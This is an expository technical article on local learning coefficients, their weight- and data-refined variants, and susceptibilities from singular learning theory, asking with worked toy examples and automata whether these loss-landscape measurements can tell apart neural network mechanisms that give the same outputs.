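# Susceptibilities and refined learning coefficients as tests for different mechanisms in neural networks

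## Same answers, different computation: the question and the background it needs

A trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed recipe that turns an input and those weights into an output. Two networks can give the same outputs on all the data anyone has checked and still compute them differently. Interpretability researchers look for the mechanism, which is how a network or part of it computes its output. They mostly inspect the activity inside a running network, or remove a part and measure how much worse the network performs. Refined local learning coefficients and susceptibilities instead use the loss (the network's average error) around the trained weights. A refined coefficient measures how freely a chosen part of the weights can vary before the loss rises, and a susceptibility measures how an average over nearby weights responds to a small change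 in the data. How well either can distinguish one mechanism from another is an open question.

Suppose the task is to sort strings of round brackets into valid and invalid. The rule Nested accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The rule Equal-Count only checks that the two totals match. Both rules accept (()()) and reject (((), but only Equal-Count accepts ))((. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on data that left out every string on which the rules disagree. A perfect score on such data doesn't show which rule a network follows, and some of the networks ended up following Nested while others followed Equal-Count.

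### Three meanings of "the same behaviour"

Nested and Equal-Count are different functions that are guaranteed to agree only on the training data. A single input such as ))(( separates them, so anyone who thinks of trying it can find out which rule a network has learned without a theory of weights. A measurement on the weights would be useful here if it could detect the difference from the training strings alone, before anyone had thought of the right test.

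A harder case is when two mechanisms agree on every possible input. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar et al., 2026) describes two small automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The strings use either the letters A and B or the digits 0 and 1, and both machines accept exactly those that contain an A or a 0. In one machine, accepted strings pass through one intermediate state and rejected strings through another, while in the other machine both kinds of string share intermediate states. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the machines, because they differ only in their intermediate states.

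Another kind of agreement is on a summary score. A common one is the effect of an ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces a component's output and records how much the predictions change. If two components do the same job and either would suffice, removing one changes almost nothing. Removing a component that does no work has the same effect, so a redundant component and an idle one get the same score. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point to this weakness of single ablations. Li and colleagues add that ablation results often fit several accounts of a network, which only finer and more demanding ablations could tell apart.

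The available evidence roughly follows this distinction. In the experiments with bracket classifiers, including those that retrain them on altered data, the networks agree on the training data, and the withheld strings provide an independent check on the mechanism. The mathematical work on Turing machines covers programs that agree on every input in the learning problem. The exhaustive study of automata requires agreement only on a finite set of test strings, so some of its machines may give different answers on longer strings, although pairs like the one above always agree.

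Two components of a language model have different jobs, and nobody has matched their outputs. Observational studies of language models, retraining experiments on them and comparisons with known circuits all rely on summary scores. They test whether the new measurements group or rank components as the older scores do, or perhaps separate components that the older scores group together. A good result on these tests is encouraging, but it is not evidence that the measurements could separate two mechanisms that compute the same function.

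### Loss, posterior and singular models

A network has d weights, written together as w. For an input x, it assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each possible output y. Its loss on an example (x,y), where y is the correct output, is −log p(y|x,w), which is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average loss over n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the expected loss over the distribution the examples come from. The shape of L as a function of w matters in what follows.

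A Bayesian statistician works with a probability distribution over weights w instead of choosing a single w. The statistician multiplies a prior density φ(w) by the probability that w gives to the observed data. The result is the posterior, a density proportional to φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), which puts most of its mass on weights with low loss. The localized posterior adds a penalty for distance from the trained weights w*, so that it describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. Real training instead follows gradients down to a single w. Gradient descent may tend to end up where the posterior puts its mass, but *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) acknowledges that this is a hypothesis with some support and not a theorem.

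Textbook statistics mostly deals with regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if different weights always produce different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the weights, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks easily fail these conditions. For example, many use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change what the network computes.

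That freedom is rather dull because every such network has it, whatever it has learned. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguished it from the kind that makes the subject worthwhile, which he calls degeneracy. This kind varies between solutions, some of which let the weights move in many more directions than others without raising the loss.

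### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, LLC for short, puts a number on the slack. Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero the volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number known as the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is simply proportional to ε^λ. Halving an already small tolerance then shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, or, as Lau and colleagues put it, λ is the number of extra bits one needs to halve the error. A lower λ means more room near the minimum. In a regular model λ is always d/2, which makes it useless for comparing one minimum with another.

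Three small losses, each with its minimum at zero, show how the exponent behaves.

For L = w² with a single weight w, w² < ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

For L = w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the allowed interval is 0.2 wide, compared with 0.02 for w². The second derivative of w⁴ at zero is zero, as it would be for a weight with no effect. Curvature therefore cannot distinguish a weakly constrained weight from an unused one, but the exponent λ can, because an unused weight contributes 0 to it.

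For L = (u+v)² with two weights, the region where L < ε is a strip along the line u = −v. Its width is proportional to ε^(1/2) and its length within the ball hardly changes, so its area scales as ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. Ji and colleagues use this example to illustrate two parameters that count as one, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If the loss were u² + v², the region would be a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1.

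When the loss is a sum of separate terms in this way, the LLC is the sum of a half for every squared direction and a quarter for every fourth power. This rule fails for products. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC at the origin is 1/4, not 3/4. The loss is zero on a cross made of the two axes, so it stays at zero if one moves along either axis but not along both at once. The exponent is determined by the axis with more low-loss volume around it, which is w₂ = 0, because the loss grows only as the fourth power of w₂.

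### What the surroundings of a point can add

The LLC at w* depends on the function the network computes at w* and on how that function changes as the weights move away from w*. So two weight settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs.

Suppose a toy network with two weights, a and b, outputs a·b²·x on input x, and the correct output is always zero. Up to a constant, the population loss is the product a²b⁴. The network outputs zero on every input both at a = 1, b = 0 and at a = 0, b = 1. Near the first setting, the loss behaves like b⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. Near the second, it behaves like a² and the LLC is 1/2. A small change to b at the first setting changes the output in proportion to the square of that change, while a small change to a at the second changes it in direct proportion.

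A difference in LLC also affects the posterior. When two solutions have equal loss, the log posterior odds favouring the neighbourhood of the one with the lower LLC are, to leading order, the difference between their LLCs times log n, where n is the number of examples. With LLCs of 2 and 2.5 and ten thousand examples, the odds are about 100 to 1. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, caution that lower-order terms may matter a good deal at realistic sample sizes.

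A real difference in LLC can come from the way the weights enter the function, as it does in the same toy network. If we replace b² with a single weight c, so that the output is a·c·x, both settings have an LLC of 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, but replacing b² with c is not such a change, because squaring has no inverse near zero. Equal LLCs also don't imply equal geometry, as w² and (u+v)² show.

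### The structural hypothesis

In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) proposed treating programs as singular points of a continuous landscape. Murfet and Troiani developed the idea for Turing machines, idealised computers that each follow a finite table of instructions. Programs are discrete, so Murfet and Troiani let the machine that runs the program misread each entry of the table with a small probability. Each set of misreading probabilities is then a point in a continuous space, and each correct program sits at a minimum of the loss. How the loss rises around that minimum depends on which misreadings flip the output, and for which inputs. If two entries work together, misreading either one tends to spoil the output on the same inputs, and that correlation appears in the second derivatives of the loss.

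From this they hypothesized that the geometry of the loss around a solution encodes the internal computational structure of a Turing machine, and potentially of other singular models such as neural networks, and that one may be able to recover that structure from data. (They state this in terms of the KL divergence, which here is the population loss minus a constant.) Since this geometry governs the posterior when data are plentiful, Wang and Murfet restate the hypothesis for neural networks as the claim that the local posterior encodes a network's internal structure. This general outlook is called structural Bayesianism.

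The claim is still a hypothesis, and a somewhat vague one. Nobody has a general formal definition of "internal structure", so Murfet and Troiani can support the claim only by working through examples. They also deny that a program has a single geometry of its own, since the geometry depends on the machine that simulates the program. For example, a machine that recognised part of the program and looked up the answer in a stored table would hide that part's structure.

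Even with the simulator fixed, different programs can look the same under some kinds of error. Two of the paper's machines accept strings that contain an A. On finding an A, the first stays in place, while the second erases it and moves left. If the only error allowed at that step is in which state to enter next, both machines have the same curvature and an LLC of 1/2, because their differences don't affect errors in that entry. The errors a researcher allows therefore partly determine which differences they can detect. Even if the whole local posterior encodes the mechanism, a single number computed from it may not reveal the mechanism.

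### Attention heads

In neural networks the components that researchers most often examine this way are attention heads.

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. For each position in a text, the head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. Each layer has several heads in parallel, and each head adds its result to a running vector that later layers take as input.

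An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the same text. For example, if "the cat" has appeared and the text reaches "the" again, the head raises the probability of "cat". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that gives each position information about which token (word or word fragment) came just before it.

A multigram head helps complete short combinations of tokens that are common across the training data, whether or not the tokens are adjacent. It relies on associations stored in the weights, so unlike an induction head, it doesn't need the combination to have appeared earlier in the text.

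## How the two measurements are defined and estimated

The LLC described so far is defined for a whole network and its training data. To measure how much freedom a single attention head has, one can freeze every weight outside the head and repeat the volume calculation with the head's own weights. One can also measure the loss on different data, such as computer code. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced both changes, separately and together. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, which is a rate of change and uses many of the same methods.

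### Refined learning coefficients

Split the weights w into v, the weights of the component C, and u, all the others, so that the trained weights are w* = (u*, v*). Let q′ be a data distribution, not necessarily the training distribution q, and let L′ be the expected loss on it. Keep u at u*, take a small ball around v*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the settings v in that ball whose loss L′(u*, v) lies within ε of L′(u*, v*). The refined coefficient is

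λ(w*; C, q′) = −lim log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ] as ε → 0.

This is the same exponent as before, calculated from how much the volume shrinks when ε is halved. Any logarithmic factor in V(ε) cancels from the ratio of the two volumes as ε → 0.

When C is one part of the network and q′ is the training distribution, λ is the weight-refined LLC. When C is the whole network and q′ is some other distribution, λ is the data-refined LLC. When C is one part of the network and q′ is some other distribution, λ is the doubly refined LLC. Wang and colleagues interpret all three as amounts of information. In their interpretation, a head's weight-refined LLC measures how much information its weights encode about all the patterns in the training data, and its doubly refined LLC measures how much they encode about the patterns in q′.

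Weight-refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole. In the earlier example L = (u+v)², freezing u leaves v², so v has an LLC of 1/2, and by symmetry so does u. The LLC of the pair is also 1/2, rather than 1, because the loss stays the same when u and v change by equal and opposite amounts, which they can't do if either is frozen.

The definition also requires v* to be a minimum of L′ within the ball. Training pushes the weights towards a minimum of the loss on q, which isn't necessarily a minimum of the loss on code or legal text. The further q′ is from q, the less likely v* is to meet this requirement.

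The target can be another model's predictions instead of a collection of texts. In one measurement, Wang and colleagues used the next-token predictions of a one-layer transformer as the target. Their loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The resulting coefficient concerns only patterns that the simpler model can already predict.

### Estimating a coefficient from an average loss

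Researchers can't compute these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights, so they draw weights from the localized posterior and average their loss. The posterior now has the form exp(−nβL′), apart from the penalty for distance, where β is the inverse temperature. A larger β concentrates the posterior more tightly on weights with low loss.

To see why an average is enough, consider the excess loss K, meaning the loss at a drawn setting minus the loss at w*. The volume with K below ε grows as ε^λ, so the volume with K close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε). A random quantity with density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε) follows a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ, and the estimator is

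λ̂ = nβ · ( average of L′ₙ over the draws − L′ₙ(w*) ),

where L′ₙ is the average loss on a finite sample from q′. For a weight-refined estimate only v varies between draws.

Wang and colleagues compare this to an ablation, except that it makes small random changes to the head's weights instead of removing its output. If w* is not a minimum, some of these changes lower the loss, and λ̂ can be negative. They acknowledge that they have no clear way to check whether w* is a minimum, and that it is unlikely to be one in the middle of training, where most of their estimates come from. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown. They trust the order of their estimates (which of two heads has the higher LLC) more than the values.

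### The susceptibility as a rate of change

Baker and colleagues consider a gradual change in the data. For h between 0 and 1, the mixture

q_h = (1−h)q + hq′

takes a fraction h of its examples from q′ and the rest from q. Its expected loss is L^h = (1−h)L + hL′, so the posterior changes smoothly with h. Choose an observable f(w), which is any function of the weights, and write ⟨f⟩_h for its posterior average when the data follow q_h. The susceptibility is

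χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨f⟩_h/dh at h = 0.

Taken literally, this requires a new posterior for the altered data and a comparison of two averages. A short calculation makes that unnecessary. Write the average as a ratio N(h)/Z(h), where

N(h) = ∫ f(w)·exp(−nβL^h(w))·φ(w) dw and Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβL^h(w))·φ(w) dw.

The derivative of L^h with respect to h is L′ − L, which we can call ΔL. Differentiating the exponential therefore brings down a factor −nβΔL. At h = 0 this gives

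N′/Z = −nβ⟨fΔL⟩ and Z′/Z = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩,

where ⟨·⟩ without a subscript is an average over the original posterior. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), which equals

−nβ( ⟨fΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The bracket is the covariance of f and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[f, ΔL].

Both quantities in the covariance use draws from the original posterior, so there is no need to retrain the network or sample again for each new q′. The covariance has a minus sign because a shift towards q′ takes probability away from weight settings that do relatively badly on q′. If f tends to be high at those settings, its average falls.

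Physicists call this kind of result a fluctuation–dissipation theorem, meaning that the way a system fluctuates when left alone determines how it responds to a small push. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) traces the version for Bayesian statistics to work by Gustafson in 1996. The theorem is exact, but only for the posterior's first-order response to h. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network retrained by gradient descent would respond in the same way.

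### Components and single tokens

To tie the response to a component, Baker and colleagues use the observable

f_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [ L(w) − L(w*) ].

The Dirac delta δ(u − u*) restricts the integral to settings where every weight outside C keeps its trained value, so the excess loss comes only from moving the weights in C. The average excess loss over these settings, multiplied by nβ, is the weight-refined LLC, which is why Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. The match is not exact, because the loss inside f_C stays the training loss while the posterior shifts, whereas a doubly refined LLC for q_h would use L^h in both f_C and the posterior.

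A shift can also point towards a single example z = (x, y). In a language model x is the preceding text and y the next token. With ℓ_z(w) for the loss on that example, the per-sample susceptibility is

χ_z = −Cov[f, ℓ_z − L].

L′ is the average of ℓ_z over examples from q′, and covariance is linear in each argument, so the mean of χ_z over q′ is exactly −Cov[f, L′ − L], the response to a shift towards q′. A researcher can therefore compute the response to any mixture by averaging the per-sample values. Over the training distribution q, these values average to zero, because a shift from q towards q changes nothing.

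Baker and colleagues checked this on a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights. For every attention head and a range of datasets (code, patents, emails and so on), they compared the average per-token value with a direct estimate for the dataset and found a correlation of 0.958. The direct estimates used a mixture containing only 10% of the new data, so the per-token averages should have been ten times as large, and the fitted slope was 9.79. The two estimates therefore agree, but both come from the same kind of sampler, so their agreement doesn't show that either is close to the true posterior value.

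The response matrix holds the per-sample values, with one row per example and one column per component. Comparing the size of entries across datasets needs care. The scale of h is arbitrary, as Baker and colleagues point out, and a dataset very unlike the training data tends to produce large responses simply because it is further from that data.

### Reading the sign

Suppose disturbances of a head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make token y less likely after context x. Then the observable and the token's loss tend to rise together, so their covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the head supports, or "expresses", this continuation.

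If the disturbances that raise the overall loss instead make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive. Baker and colleagues then say that the head "suppresses" y, which it might do directly or by promoting another token.

This reading applies after each head's mean over all the sampled tokens is subtracted, so the sign is relative to that head's average. A negative value means more support than usual for that head. A positive value means less support than usual, which need not be active opposition.

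### An example with two weights

Imagine a model with two weights, a and b, both equal to zero after training. The data come in two types, equally common. The loss is a² on type 1 and b² on type 2, so a matters only for type 1 and b only for type 2. The overall loss is

L = a²/2 + b²/2.

With b frozen, the loss is a²/2 and the weight-refined LLC of a is 1/2. The same holds for b with a frozen, so the weight-refined LLC does not distinguish the two weights.

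With type 1 alone, the loss becomes a², and a keeps its LLC of 1/2. Moving b doesn't change this loss, so the allowed volume is the whole interval however small the tolerance, and the LLC of b drops to 0. The two weights therefore have different doubly refined LLCs, even though their weight-refined LLCs are the same.

The estimator gives the same values. If we leave out the penalty for distance, the posterior for a is a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβ). The average of a²/2 is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2.

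For the susceptibility, take a²/2 as the observable and shift the data towards type 1. The change in loss is

ΔL = a² − (a²/2 + b²/2) = a²/2 − b²/2.

Since a and b are independent in the posterior, the b² term has zero covariance with a²/2. Only the variance of a²/2 remains, which for this bell curve is 1/(2(nβ)²), so χ = −1/(2(nβ)²). A shift towards type 2 reverses the sign of ΔL, so χ = +1/(2(nβ)²).

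We can check this without the covariance formula. When the data mixture shifts by h towards type 1, the loss is (1+h)a²/2 + (1−h)b²/2, and the average of a²/2 is 1/(2nβ(1+h)). Its slope at h = 0 is −1/(2nβ), and dividing by nβ gives the same χ. The slope is negative because more type 1 data keeps a closer to zero. For b, with b²/2 as the observable, the slope and χ are both positive.

| Weight | LLC, all data | LLC, type 1 only | LLC, type 2 only | χ towards type 1 | χ towards type 2 |
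|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/(2(nβ)²) | +1/(2(nβ)²) |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/(2(nβ)²) | −1/(2(nβ)²) |

The entry for a and type 2 is positive even though the weight a has no effect on type 2, so its covariance with the type 2 loss is zero. The susceptibility is positive because the definition subtracts L. More of type 2 means less of type 1, and with less of type 1 to fit, a is freer to move. The sign alone therefore can't show whether a component with a positive susceptibility opposes a continuation or is merely irrelevant to it.

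The example also shows why the choice of observable matters. If we use the whole loss, a²/2 + b²/2, the responses of the two halves cancel, so the total response to a shift towards either type is exactly zero.

### Sampling with SGLD

For real networks the draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. A run, or chain, starts at the trained weights v* and repeats the step

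v ← v − (s/2)·[ nβ·∇L_m(u*, v) + γ·(v − v*) ] + noise.

Here s is the step size, L_m is the loss on a small random batch of data, and ∇L_m is its gradient with respect to the component's weights. The noise is Gaussian with variance s in every weight. The gradient term pulls v towards lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards v*, and the noise keeps it moving. If the steps are small and numerous enough, the settings along the way behave approximately like draws from

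exp{ −nβLₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2)·‖v − v*‖² }.

Wang and colleagues set the localization strength γ to 200, and Baker and colleagues set it to 300. Both teams used nβ = 30, a step size of 0.001 and four chains, with 200 draws per chain for the LLCs and for the susceptibilities of whole datasets. Baker and colleagues reduced this to 100 draws for per-token susceptibilities.

These settings are far from the limit in the definitions. Since L is the average loss per token, nβ = 30 gives a posterior only as concentrated as the ordinary posterior after 30 predicted tokens. The γ term is a large part of what keeps the draws near w*. With γ = 200, it limits the standard deviation of each weight to about 0.07, however flat the loss is.

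This affects what the estimator measures. For a single weight with loss kw²/2 the true LLC is 1/2, whatever the positive curvature k. With the γ term in place, the exact posterior average gives

λ̂ = nβk / ( 2(nβk + γ) ).

At nβ = 30 and γ = 200 this is about 0.07 for k = 1 and 0.47 for k = 100. A gently curved direction adds much less to λ̂ than a sharply curved one, although their LLCs are equal. In practice λ̂ depends on ordinary curvature as well as the exponent, which is another reason to trust comparisons between heads more than the values themselves.

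The estimate of the susceptibility also differs from the definition in using a sampled loss instead of the population loss. Elliott and Murfet report a proof, in a companion paper, that the estimate converges to the true susceptibility as nβ grows without bound and β goes to zero. This supports the method in principle, but the proof doesn't give the size of the error at nβ = 30, and it assumes exact posterior averages, which SGLD only approximates.

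Baker and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the quality of its sampling. Successive draws resemble each other, and averaging over several chains only partly helps. They also call the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood".

### Two kinds of chain and an unknown constant

The component observable needs a chain of its own for every component, because the delta allows only that component's weights to move. It also needs one chain in which all the weights move. The reason lies in the derivation above: shifting the data changes the normalizing integral Z, and Z runs over the whole network. Write K for the excess training loss L − L(w*). For each example z, Baker and colleagues compute

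χ̂_z = −avg_C[ K·(ℓ_z − L) ] + avg_C[ K ] · avg_full[ ℓ_z − L ],

where avg_C averages over the component's chain and avg_full over the unrestricted one. In practice finite-sample losses stand in for L.

This expression equals minus the covariance of K and ℓ_z − L within the component's chain, plus avg_C[K] times the difference between avg_full[ℓ_z − L] and avg_C[ℓ_z − L]. The second term arises because the two chains differ. It depends on how the example's loss changes when the weights in the rest of the network vary, so a component's entry in the response matrix also depends on the rest of the network.

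In the two-weight example, the formula gives −3/(4(nβ)²) for *a* towards type 1 and +3/(4(nβ)²) towards type 2. The signs are the same as before, but the magnitudes are 1.5 times as large because of the difference between the chains.

The estimate also omits a constant factor, the posterior density at u = u*, which the average of f_C includes by definition. This density is the ratio of two normalizing integrals, Z_C/Z_full. Nobody computes the ratio, so each component's estimates are off by an unknown factor. Elliott and Murfet show that this does little harm because the factor depends on the component but not on the example. It therefore multiplies a whole column of the response matrix, and subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels it exactly. In the two-weight example, the column for a becomes −1 and +1 whether we start from the values with 1/2 or those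 with 3/4.

Standardization removes the unknown constant, but it also gives every column the same spread, so it discards differences in how strongly components respond to the data. The standardized response matrix therefore shows the pattern of a head's responses across examples but not their strength. If a head does nothing, its column contains only sampling noise, and dividing by the column's tiny standard deviation makes that noise as large as the signal from a head that responds strongly.

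The cost grows with the number of components, since each one needs a chain. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 on one checkpoint of a model with 410 million weights and $5,000 on one with 1.4 billion, covering all 384 attention heads in each. (Both belong to Pythia, a family of openly available language models.)

### A whole new distribution or a small step

A data-refined LLC replaces the training distribution with another distribution, q′. Both the SGLD steps and the final average use the loss on q′, so ten datasets and sixteen heads require 160 sets of chains. Susceptibilities reuse the chains run on the original data. Each added dataset only requires evaluating its loss on the existing draws, which takes little enough compute to do for hundreds of thousands of individual tokens.

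The small step also partly avoids the problem that the trained weights may be far from a minimum of the loss on q′. They should still be close to a minimum of the loss on a mixture that is 90% training data. Baker and colleagues give this as their reason for using a 10% mixture when they estimate the response to a dataset.

A nonzero susceptibility doesn't imply that the LLC is changing, even though the two are built from similar quantities. In the two-weight example, as the data shifts gradually from the even mixture towards type 2, the loss along a is (1−h)a²/2. Its LLC stays at 1/2 for every h below 1 and falls to 0 only at h = 1, when no type 1 data remains. The susceptibility is nonzero from the start because it depends on the steepness of the loss as well as the exponent.

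Some measurements combine the data-refined LLC's change of distribution with the susceptibility's small step. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the susceptibility's definition to any smooth parameter h of the data, including ones other than the share of a second dataset. They trained a transformer on square grids whose sites are filled or empty, keeping only grids with a connected path of filled sites from bottom to top. Here h is the probability of filling a site before that selection. The training data mixed values of h from 0.35 to 0.6, but they took the derivative at individual values in that range, each time using the posterior for that value alone.

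When the data have no natural parameter, Hitchcock and colleagues create one by choosing a measurable feature ψ(x) and re-weighting each example by exp(hψ(x)). The derivative at h = 0 gives the response to putting slightly more weight on examples with high ψ.

### When the observable is another example's loss

The observable in the covariance formula need not involve a component. If f is the loss on another example z′, the susceptibility measures how giving more weight to z would change the model's expected loss on z′. Statisticians have long used influence functions to estimate this kind of effect, usually to find which training examples are responsible for a prediction.

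The classical influence function needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Elliott and Murfet show that in a regular model, the susceptibility of an observable agrees with the classical influence function to leading order, apart from a factor of 1/(nβ). In a singular model the Hessian has no inverse, so the classical formula can't be used, but the covariance still exists and SGLD can estimate it. The Bayesian influence of a training example z on a query z′ is −β·Cov[ℓ_z′, ℓ_z], which equals the rate at which the expected loss on z′ changes as the weight of z in the training set increases. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) develops this method for single trained networks and reports that it matches the best classical approximations at tracing predictions to training data, while scaling better to large models.

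*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, 2025) uses the same covariance, without the factor −β, to measure how similar two examples are. They count as similar if random changes to the weights tend to raise or lower their losses together. Adam applied this to an image classifier to map which pictures the network treats alike.

In the two-weight example, the losses a² and b² have zero covariance, so the loss kernel correctly shows that the model handles the two types of data independently. It doesn't show which weight handles which type. Determining that requires an observable attached to part of the network, such as a²/2.

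## What the mathematics says can and cannot be separated

The two-weight example compared parts of a single solution. When we compare two solutions that give the same answers, the measurements can be wrong in two ways. They can miss a real difference because different mechanisms respond in the same way, or they can give a false alarm because the same mechanism responds differently in each solution. A few machines are simple enough that we can work out exactly how each error occurs.

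### A machine that recovers from its own faults

Snikkers and colleagues analyse an automaton with two states, "reject" and "accept". It starts in reject, and its inputs are strings of between one and T copies of the letter A. Every run lasts T steps, so if the string is shorter than T, the machine reads blanks for the remaining steps. When it reads an A in reject, it stays there with probability w and otherwise moves to accept. A blank always moves it from reject to accept, and it never leaves accept. The right answer is always "accept", so w = 0 is a correct solution.

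Take T = 3. On the string A, the machine reads one letter and then two blanks. Even if it fails to move on the letter, the first blank puts it in the right state, and the same goes for AA. Only AAA leaves no room for a blank. The machine gets AAA wrong if it fails three times in a row, which has probability w³. For general T, the error probability is w^T on the longest string and zero on all the others. Snikkers and colleagues define the loss as the average squared error probability, so

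H(w) = q_T · w^(2T),

where q_T is the share of the longest string in the data. (The usual logarithmic loss has the same shape near a solution once one mixes a little random noise into both the labels and the predictions.)

The second derivative of H is 2T(2T−1)·q_T·w^(2T−2). This is zero at w = 0 when T is 2 or more, so only the LLC distinguishes w from an unused weight, as with w⁴ in the introduction. The loss stays below ε as long as w is below (ε/q_T)^(1/(2T)), which makes the LLC 1/(2T), or 1/6 for T = 3.

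The susceptibilities follow from a fact in the previous section, that the excess loss has a gamma distribution under the posterior. In the notation of Snikkers and colleagues, β replaces the earlier nβ. When β is large the variance of H is λ/β², or 1/(6β²) for T = 3. Suppose the three strings are equally common. The loss on AAA is w⁶, which is 3H, so it exceeds the average loss by 2H. The loss on A and on AA is zero, which is H below the average. With H itself as the observable, the formula χ = −Cov[H, ΔL] gives

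χ = 1/(6β²) for A, 1/(6β²) for AA, and −1/(3β²) for AAA.

The value for AAA is negative because more weight on AAA raises the loss at large w. The posterior then concentrates near w = 0 and the average loss falls. More weight on A or AA takes weight away from AAA, the only string whose loss depends on w, so the posterior spreads out and the average loss rises. As in the two-weight example, the value is positive for inputs on which the weight has no effect.

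At T = 1 the only string is A, and the machine has no time to recover from a fault. A single fault therefore gives the wrong answer, so the loss is w² and the LLC is 1/2. The machine has the same instructions and gives the same answer as before, when the LLC was 1/6. The LLC was lower in that case because the machine could tolerate faults.

### The same answers without the recovery

Changing T also changes the learning problem, since the longer time limit comes with more strings. To make a comparison within one problem, we can keep T = 3 and the three equally common strings, but alter one instruction so that a blank leaves the machine's state unchanged. A fault on the string A now makes the answer wrong, because no later step corrects it. The error probabilities become w, w² and w³, and near w = 0 the loss is approximately w²/3. The same calculation as above gives the second column of values.

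| T = 3, equal input weights | Blank moves the machine to accept | Blank changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability on A, AA, AAA | 0, 0, w³ | w, w², w³ |
| Loss near w = 0 | w⁶/3 | w²/3 |
| LLC | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| χ for A | 1/(6β²) | −1/β² |
| χ for AA | 1/(6β²) | 1/(2β²) |
| χ for AAA | −1/(3β²) | 1/(2β²) |

Both machines accept all three strings when w = 0, but both measurements distinguish the machines. If the loss is allowed to rise by one millionth, w can be as large as 0.12 in the machine that recovers, but only about 0.0017 in the one that doesn't. The negative susceptibility also moves from AAA to A. Standardizing the columns would preserve this change in pattern but remove the difference in size.

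Whether this is a difference in mechanism depends on how mechanism is defined. When nothing goes wrong, both machines move to accept on the first A and stay there, so their runs are identical at every step. They differ only in the instruction for a blank in the reject state, which is never used in a run without faults. The result is a false alarm if the mechanism is defined by the states a machine passes through, but a success if error correction counts as part of the mechanism.

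When Snikkers and colleagues test automata in bulk, they treat solutions that differ only in unused instructions as equivalent, and keep one representative in which every unused instruction preserves the current state. Applying that convention to the absorbing automaton would replace the machine that recovers with the one that doesn't, and raise the LLC for w from 1/6 to 1/2. The LLC would change because the loss around a solution depends on what the machine would do after a fault as well as on what it does without one. Murfet and Troiani note that runs with errors may fail to halt where the normal run would have finished long before.

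### The general bound on the coefficient

The link between fault tolerance and a low LLC holds for Turing machines in general. Suppose a researcher allows d kinds of error, each with its own small probability, and the machine still gives the right output on every input whenever at most C of these errors occur. Murfet and Troiani prove that

λ ≤ d / (2(C+1)).

A wrong output needs at least C+1 errors, so near the solution its probability is at most a constant times r^(C+1), where r is the distance from the solution. Squaring this bounds the loss by a constant times r^(2(C+1)). The loss therefore stays below ε for every setting within a distance of the solution proportional to ε^(1/(2(C+1))). In d dimensions, this region has a volume proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))). The full low-loss region is at least as large, so its volume exponent, the LLC, is at most d/(2(C+1)). A machine with no fault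 tolerance has C = 0, which gives the usual upper bound of d/2. In the absorbing automaton, d is 1 and C is T−1, and the LLC equals the bound.

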